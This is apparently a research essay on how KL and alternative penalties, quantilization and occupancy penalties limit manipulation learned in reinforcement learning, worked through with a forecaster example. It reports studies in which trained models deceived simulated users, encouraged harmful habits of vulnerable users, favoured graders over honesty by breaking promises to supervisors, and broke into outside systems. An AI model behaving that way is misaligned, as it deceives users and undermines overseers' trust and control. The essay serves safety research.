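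That result is less reassuring at the weakest penalties in use. At β = 0.001, always producing the sequence would incur a penalty of 1.34 for a gain of 2.57, so it would score higher on the training objective than the original model does. Other texts may score higher still. The model would not learn this particular sequence, but only because training would never sample it.

Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also note that Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall during training even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They favor the explanation that errors depend on true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

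A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score cannot have the heavy-tailed problem, because its reward is never above zero. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, but its maximum is also zero. If a forecaster were rewarded by trading profits, and some rare forecasts could move a market and earn enormous profits on average, the penalty might do little to restrain manipulation. Volatile markets alone would not cause this, because training averages over luck. Developers could cap the reward, although Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

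Another response to reward errors is to make the reward pessimistic. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces an uncertain reward with −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is over beliefs about the true reward and this β can differ from the one in the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, an output whose true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 gets 0.07 instead of 0.5. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training against a reward model made pessimistic in a different way no longer needed a KL penalty. These methods address mistakes in estimating the reward, so they would not restrain a forecaster that makes a bank fail, because it really does get the higher Brier score.

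### Total variation and chi-squared penalties

If KL is too lenient toward rare behavior, one alternative is to cap the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one policy into the other. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that under this cap, training raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

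Moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the cap wherever it goes, so the policy moves all the probability the cap allows to the best action. If that action is manipulation and the cap is 10 percentage points, a forecaster that manipulated 1% of the time ends at 11%, and one that manipulated one time in a million ends at just over 10%. The cap guarantees that no behavior becomes more than 10 percentage points more common, but a rare behavior can increase by as much as a common one. The cap even allows actions that the reference policy never takes, which a finite KL divergence rules out.

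The chi-squared divergence errs in the other direction. It is half the average of (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs. (Some papers omit the half.) Where KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, chi-squared depends on the ratio itself, so making a rare output common incurs a much larger penalty. Balancing rewards against this penalty, as in the KL derivation, gives

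π(y)/π0(y) = 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β,

where r̄ is the average reward under π0. If this is negative for some output, the policy drops that output and a different constant replaces r̄. The ratio now grows in proportion to the reward, instead of exponentially. For the two-report forecaster, the manipulative share becomes

s = b + b(1 − b)Δ/β,

up to a maximum of 100%. With Δ = 0.15, the two penalties give:

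| β | Penalty | b = 1% | b = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | KL | 4.3% | 0.0004% |
| | chi-squared | 2.5% | 0.0003% |
| 0.02 | KL | 95% | 0.2% |
| | chi-squared | 8.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0.01 | KL | nearly 100% | 77% |
| | chi-squared | 16% | 0.002% |
| 0.001 | KL | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| | chi-squared | 100% | 0.015% |

Rarity now protects against manipulation much more than it does under KL. Making manipulation 10,000 times rarer divides the β at which it becomes the majority by about 10,000, whereas under KL it divides that β by three.

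Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend a chi-squared penalty because learned rewards contain errors. A reward model trained on the reference policy's outputs gets few examples of rare outputs, so its scores for them are unreliable. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much those errors can grow when the policy changes, whereas KL does not limit this growth enough.

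In their illustration, the reference policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled comparisons. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data may well contain neither, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a policy trained with a KL penalty takes the worthless action 96% of the time. With an equally strong chi-squared penalty, the policy takes it 0.6% of the time and takes the safe action nearly all the rest. A stronger KL penalty would avoid the mistake only by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, including its inferior actions.

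In practice, the method combines chi-squared with KL, which keeps every output's probability above zero and makes it possible to train directly on preference data. The resulting policy provably does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This guarantee assumes that the model can represent the right policy, and its error term grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Choosing the best β also requires information that developers don't have. The most important limitation is that the method isn't guaranteed to find an excellent action that π0 rarely takes, and in the example it misses the action worth 1.

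This guarantee concerns estimation errors, so it doesn't directly cover a forecaster whose score is exact but leaves out the fate of the bank. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address this case. They assume only that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation ρ above zero with the true reward under the reference policy. Their Theorem 5.1 then states that

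true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where gains are relative to the reference policy, σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence without the half. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the true reward.

The theorem suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − ρ²). Suppose a forecaster's reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 under π0 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward, so that λ is 0.043. A policy that always makes a report with a 1% base rate has a χ² of 99 and incurs a penalty of 0.43. The penalty rises to 43 if the report's base rate is one in a million. Both penalties are larger than a manipulation gain of 0.15, so neither policy would be worth adopting for that gain.

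The weak point is ρ, which developers would have to estimate even though they generally cannot measure the true reward. If one output in a million is manipulative, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. If those manipulative outputs were harmful enough, the true correlation could be far below the sample correlation, and the calculated penalty would be too weak.

### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

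Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies, rather than the actions they take in each situation, as the usual penalty does. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The change makes no difference for a chat model that gives one reply to a prompt, but it can make a large difference for an agent.

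In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded partly for saving money gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Suppose a forecaster's single alarming report permanently makes an event easier to predict. A penalty on actions applies only to that report, while a penalty on occupancy also applies to every later day spent in a market that the reference policy would rarely have produced.

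They compared the penalties in several environments, training with a flawed reward and then measuring the true one. Higher numbers are better, and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Training | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
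| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | n/a |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | n/a |

The penalties in the occupancy rows compare both situations and actions. In the pandemic simulation, comparing only situations worked even better, and KL then did slightly better than chi-squared.

These results support penalizing occupancy much more clearly than they support replacing KL with chi-squared. For the chat model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, while KL's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.27. Each figure also comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring true reward. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who has to guess. Occupancy is harder to penalize because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large problem. The researchers instead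 estimated it from the output of a second network, which they trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior.

### Quantilization

A more direct way to protect against rare behavior is to limit how much training can multiply the probability of any action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take or, here, π0.

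A quantilizer with q = 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. With q = 1%, it is at most a hundred times. These limits hold for any kind of harm, however large the reward for causing it.

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee for the same reward if developers know nothing else about the harm. *When to use quantilization* explains that this is because an adversary could place all the harm on whichever action a strategy has made disproportionately likely. A KL-regularized policy is vulnerable to this because it can multiply a rare action's probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

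For the forecaster, manipulative reports score higher than honest ones, so a quantilizer includes them all in its top fraction, and their share becomes b/q, up to 100%. The table below applies one setting of each method to manipulation that gains 0.15. The last column shows the useful correction from the earlier example, where reporting an accurate 70% instead of 50% gains 0.04.

| Method | Manipulation, b = 1% | Manipulation, b = one in a million | Correct report, initially 10% |
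|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.01 | nearly 100% | 77% | 86% |
| Total variation, cap of 10 points | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 16% | 0.002% | 46% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10% | 0.001% | 100% |

The quantilizer looks best here partly because the correct report makes up exactly the top 10%. If the correct report had started at a probability of 1%, the quantilizer would have raised it to only 10%, like the manipulation. The size of the gain also makes no difference to a quantilizer. It would multiply the probability of manipulation by ten for an advantage of 0.0001, whereas a KL penalty at β = 0.01 would leave that probability almost unchanged.

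How much a quantilizer manipulates depends on its base distribution, π0. If π0 manipulates 10% of the time and those actions score highest, a 10% quantilizer manipulates every time. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions, because ten successive choices with q = 10% can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under π0. Ranking whole sequences and sampling from the top 10% would keep the factor at ten, but is harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of situations is finite.

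Experiments have been less favorable than the theory. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In all three tasks, they beat agents that maximized the flawed reward. But only one quantilizer, with q = 1% in the task of making a one-legged robot hop, clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey suggests that having few demonstrations and learning from them imperfectly can undermine the guarantee. He also shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its measured reward. If the measured reward can be too low by any amount but too high by at most a fixed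 amount, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

Chi-squared penalties and quantilization, applied to whole episodes, would also restrain the long-lived agents that worry Cohen and colleagues. The agent in the earlier example gains 0.01 per step once it starts manipulating. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, manipulation becomes the majority after 100 steps. Under a chi-squared penalty of the same strength on whole episodes, that takes about 110,000 steps, and under a 10% quantilizer manipulation never becomes the majority.

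But these methods restrain rare behavior whether it is harmful or not. A reasoning model that solves a hard problem once in 22,000 attempts would remain almost as unlikely to solve it, even though training is meant to make such successes common. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in their own remedy, which they expect to allow decently superhuman performance but not the best possible. Developers who want new abilities from reinforcement learning therefore have a reason to choose a KL penalty, or no penalty, over the methods that restrain rare manipulation most.

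## Testing the prediction on trained models

The share formula predicts how often a trained policy will manipulate from three quantities that researchers can measure or look up before training: the base rate b, the manipulation gain Δ and the penalty strength β. In terms of log-odds, the formula is a straight line,

log(s/(1 − s)) = log(b/(1 − b)) + Δ/β,

where s is the manipulative share after training. If researchers train one model at several penalty strengths and plot the log-odds of manipulation against 1/β, the points should lie on a line with slope Δ that starts from the reference policy's own log-odds.

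### Predicting the rate before training

For a forecaster, the test has five steps:

1. Sample the reference policy on the training prompts and label each forecast as manipulative or honest. The manipulative share is b.
2. For the same prompts, collect pairs of manipulative and honest forecasts that are otherwise alike, and score them with the training reward. The average difference is Δ. Each forecast needs its own outcome, so this usually requires a simulator.
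3. Take β from the recipe, after checking the reward scale and whether the reference policy resets. For a run without a penalty, convert the length of the run into an effective β.
4. Calculate the predicted share for each β and record it.
5. Train until the manipulation rate stops changing, then sample and label again.

Recipes that penalize the opposite divergence or divide rewards by their spread have their own formulas, which don't give a straight line.

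The table shows the worked example's predictions for five runs with b = 1%. In the "single gain" columns, every manipulative report gains 0.15. The "mixed gains" columns use the earlier mix, in which nine in ten manipulative reports gain 0.024 and the rest 0.15.

| 1/β | Single gain: share | Log-odds | Mixed gains: share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | −3.1 | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| 20 | 17% | −1.6 | 3.4% | −3.4 |
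| 30 | 48% | −0.1 | 10% | −2.2 |
| 40 | 80% | 1.4 | 30% | −0.8 |
| 50 | 95% | 2.9 | 65% | 0.6 |

With mixed gains, the line bends upward, and its slope rises from 0.08 to nearly 0.15. This bend is consistent with the theory, because the larger gains come to dominate as the penalty weakens. A line that flattened well below 100% would be harder to explain.

The estimate of b doesn't have to be very precise. With 10,000 samples and a true rate of 1%, it will usually be within 20% of the true rate, and a 20% error moves the predicted log-odds by about 0.2. Errors in Δ matter more because the formula divides them by β. An error of 0.01 moves the log-odds by 0.1 at β = 0.1 and by 0.5 at β = 0.02. Brier scores are also noisy. In the worked example, a report of 100% scores 0 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, so it takes about 900 simulated outcomes to get the standard error of its average score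 down to 0.01.

Matched pairs isolate the effect of manipulation itself on reward, but how often the trained policy manipulates also depends on other features that manipulative outputs share. If they happen to be longer and the reward is higher for longer outputs, manipulation will become more common for that reason too. To predict the total change, researchers can weight every sample from the reference policy by exp(average reward/β) and calculate the manipulative samples' share of the total weight. When β is small, a handful of samples may have nearly all the weight, which makes the prediction unreliable.

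### Reasons a test can mislead

If 10,000 samples from the reference policy contain no manipulation, b could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. With Δ = 0.15, this bound is enough to predict that manipulation stays in the minority when β is above 0.019, but it is of little use for weaker penalties. Training might also never sample the behavior. One solution is to fine-tune the reference model on a few examples of manipulation first, so that b is large enough to measure, and then repeat the test with smaller values of b.

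Faulty classifiers can make a correct theory look wrong. Suppose a model manipulates one time in a million, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest forecasts. The measured b is then about 1%, and the formula predicts 95% manipulation at β = 0.02. The true rate after training is 0.2%, because the mislabeled forecasts earn no extra reward. The classifier would measure 1.2%, far below the predicted 95%, so the penalty would seem to work much better than it does. A classifier can also miss manipulation that takes a new form during training, so people need to check samples of forecasts with each label at every checkpoint.

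A model may also learn to manipulate on tasks outside the test. To detect this, researchers can include prompts on which manipulation doesn't increase reward, such as sealed forecasts of events that a published forecast would influence. If extreme forecasts become more common on these prompts too, the extra reward they get when published can't be the direct cause of that increase.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

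Some experiments cover parts of this test. GX-Chen and colleagues' simulated policies switched outputs at about the penalty strength that the formula predicts, but the outputs were abstract and the rewards were known exactly. Cohen and colleagues' teacher experiment compared only two divergence budgets, too few to show whether the log-odds follow a line.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes runs in which models such as Olmo-7b learned to exploit flaws in their grading. The researchers looked for emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of misbehavior starts to show others. They saw more of it without a penalty, in runs where the model reasoned about the exploit. Comparing runs with and without a penalty again gives only two points, and the measured misbehavior was outside the rewarded task, so it has no obvious Δ. The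 results are therefore better evidence about how behavior spreads between tasks than about the share formula.

### Manipulating simulated users

Direct evidence that reward training can produce manipulation goes back to 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

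- In therapy talks, users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved of replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterward.
- In political conversations, users approved of agreement.

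Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks of harmful choices. It sometimes tried to talk users out of trips it could not book.

The training method was an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). In each round, the current model talks to users, and KTO fits a new model to the ratings for use in the next round. KTO has no separate KL term. Its loss takes each output's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π0(y)), subtracts an estimate of the KL divergence, multiplies the result by β and passes it through an S-shaped curve. When the gap between an approved output's log-ratio and the estimate is large and positive, the curve is flat and training hardly raises the output's probability. A larger β makes the curve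 flatten at a smaller gap.

This restrains the policy less than a KL penalty of the same nominal strength. If good and bad ratings have equal weight, the loss keeps improving as the policy gives more probability to any output that users usually approve of, so the target does not have the exponential form. The loss also flattens late. At β = 0.1, an output whose log-ratio is 13.8 above the estimate still gets 64% of the maximum gradient, and 13.8 nats is enough to raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to nearly one. The restraint weakens further if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

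So these experiments can't test the straight line in 1/β, but the main finding probably doesn't depend on KTO. In preliminary runs, Williams and colleagues got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-rated conversations. The large reward gains are a more likely explanation than KTO. If approval is worth 1 and disapproval 0, even a standard KL penalty with β = 0.1 would raise the rate of a behavior from one in 10,000 to 69%.

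Training still had to reach a behavior that the model rarely showed. The researchers suggest that KTO is good at detecting how small changes to harmless replies raise the reward. A slightly more permissive reply gets a slightly better rating, and the next round of training starts from there. This resembles the forecaster whose mild exaggerations widen the bell curve until extreme reports are common enough to sample.

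Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a language model as a judge to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The KL formula suggests why an imperfect filter has so little effect. At β = 0.1, catching nine in ten manipulative outputs offsets a reward advantage of only 0.23, and approval was worth far more. The remaining outputs are also the ones the judge can't recognize, so a similar judge would miss them when used to measure the result.

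A classifier that reads the model's reasoning would also have had trouble. When the researchers gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, even though training had included no such reasoning.

### A separate target for each prompt

Most users probably don't reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Those who gave exploitable ratings had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

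Exploitable users can strongly affect a policy even when they are only 2% of users, because the regularized optimum reweights outputs separately for each prompt, regardless of how often the prompt occurs. Suppose harmful encouragement has a base rate of 1%, and exploitable users approve of it while everyone else disapproves, so that Δ is +1 for exploitable users and −1 for others. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy encourages exploitable users 99.6% of the time and others 0.00005% of the time, whatever the mix of users. If the policy could not tell the two groups apart, the average Δ would be 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and the behavior would nearly vanish.

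The amount of manipulation therefore depends on how reliable the cues are. Suppose a cue appears in the descriptions of 90% of exploitable users and 5% of others. Because exploitable users are rare, only 27% of users with the cue are exploitable, and manipulating users with the cue loses reward on average. If the cue appears for only 1% of the others, 65% of users with it are exploitable, manipulating them gains 0.29 reward on average, and the policy does so 16% of the time at β = 0.1. The simulated descriptions deliberately made the cue very clear. In real conversations, a low proportion of vulnerable users would offer some protection against manipulation wherever the signs of vulnerability are ambiguous.

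Targeting also makes manipulation harder to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and their manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. A test that averages over typical prompts can't reveal a behavior confined to a few users, so the procedure above needs separate estimates of b and Δ for each group of users the model might distinguish.

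Evidence from reasoning tasks also supports this picture. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, rather than one strategy for all of them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a case where a model could not sort the prompts. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggestion from "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how often the model changed its answer to match when they changed the suggestion.

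Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect was near zero. Questions in this format have four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

Following a wrong suggestion never earns any reward, so a policy that was optimal on each prompt would not follow one. But the model could identify wrong suggestions only by solving the arithmetic, which a model this small often can't do. It instead learned one rule for all the prompts, based on how well following suggestions worked on average.

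### Traits that many tasks support

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one task changes its behavior on others. Soubki and colleagues describe the result with an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s(x, y) be the amount of some trait in an output, such as 1 for manipulative and 0 for honest, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the output's probability. If the outputs' scores don't change, the change in the average trait is

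ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the factor and the trait. A trait spreads when the outputs that show it become more likely, whether or not the reward has anything to do with it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. It is the same effect as when manipulation spreads because the manipulative outputs happen to be longer.

The share formula is the special case where ω = exp(r/β)/Z. A short natural-gradient step of size η gives ω = 1 + η(r − r̄) and changes a yes/no trait on one prompt by ηs(1 − s)Δ. In real models, though, all prompts share the same parameters, so ω on one prompt also depends on the rewards for all the other training prompts.

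Across all their sycophancy runs, Soubki and colleagues' estimates from this equation ended within 0.033 of the measured change. The equation is true by definition, and they calculated ω from the model after each update, so the match shows only that a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the covariance. They note that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and does not forecast a run.

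In another experiment, which is closer to a prediction, they tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active, mostly within the first five updates. The initial correlation did not predict the size of the change. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they also confirmed that a trait absent from every output cannot spread, however well it would correlate with reward.

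*Physics of RL* asks when a trait that helps on many tasks will beat skills that help on only one. Its example is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. The post divides attempts at each task into reward-seeking attempts, with probability p and average reward S, and all others, with average reward L. The expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L.

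Training raises p if S is larger than L, but it also improves both S and L. If the ordinary skills for a task catch up quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

Adding more tasks can let reward-seeking win out over ordinary skills. If reward-seeking learned on one task carries over to the others and ordinary skills do not, each new task makes reward-seeking spread faster but doesn't speed up learning of the ordinary skills. In the post's simulations, the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win rises as its initial probability falls, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. This held with up to 10,000 tasks, including when the tasks differed and carry-over depended on how similar they were.

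A rough calculation shows how such a line can arise. Under a plain gradient, a rare trait with starting rate p reaches the majority in a time roughly proportional to 1/p, as in the earlier comparison of training times. If ordinary skills catch up after a fixed time, reward-seeking that starts 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many tasks to support it. Under a natural gradient, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Lowering the starting rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would then raise the required support only about 1.7 times, so a low starting rate would protect much less.

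The toy model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Honest skills such as arithmetic also carry over, and if they do so as easily as reward-seeking, adding tasks gives reward-seeking no edge. The post offers the model as a source of hypotheses, notes that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, and proposes testing them on language models built to have known values of S, L and carry-over.

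Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model and means that, for a forecaster, b and Δ on forecasting questions may not be enough to predict manipulation, because training on coding tasks may be strengthening the relevant trait.

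### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because it usually produces the same behavior as good intentions. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it could cheat on a test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. An old game-playing agent hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward.

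*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell the motives apart. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, each will use the style its own grader prefers more often than the other copy does. The documents need to include users' opposing preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

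The researchers report this difference in log-odds, where the share formula is linear. They tested the method on versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party for each version. A version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards moved toward the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. According to a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed far less.

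They then applied it to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

The clearest example concerns honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with about 300 samples per figure:

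| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Before it was given any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both sets of documents, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This effect changes the separate rates more than the difference between them.

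The results apply to coding and a few honesty tests, on a model without the safety training a released product would have. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents, and on some tasks the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. Still, the change over training is hard to attribute to the documents alone, because preferences between the other parties changed much less.

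*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The attempt did not reproduce the increase in reward-seeking.

The studies differ in ways that could matter. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late points within one company's capabilities run, while vigji compared an open model before and after a training stage, as a project for a course in alignment research. The models also had different starting points and training tasks. If the toy model is right, Olmo's training may have been too narrow or too short for reward-seeking to become dominant, but neither study varied the number of tasks. A model might also show no effect because it poorly understands what a grader is, or because the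 documents did not change its beliefs enough to affect its code. The null result shows that this kind of training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the finding for o3.

Reinforcement learning did change a related trait in Olmo, how often the model remarks that it might be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that such remarks almost never appeared during pretraining, became much more common after supervised fine-tuning, nearly disappeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. However, a model can notice a test without trying to please its grader, and vice versa.

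Reward-seeking in a forecaster would undermine the assumption that training makes a behavior common only after rewarding it. Meinke believes this has already happened outside forecasting. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, models broke into outside systems in pursuit of a high score, and he thinks it very unlikely that training had ever rewarded such break-ins. A forecaster that learned reward-seeking on settled questions could start steering events the first time it found out that its forecasts would be published.

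Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could fine-tune one copy of a forecaster on documents saying that readers act on its forecasts before the outcome is settled, and another on documents saying that its forecasts stay sealed. They would then ask both copies the same questions about events with several fixed points, any of which an honest forecaster could publish. If the first copy favored the best-scoring fixed point, and did so more strongly at later checkpoints, training would have increased its tendency to steer, even if all its training questions had been about the past.
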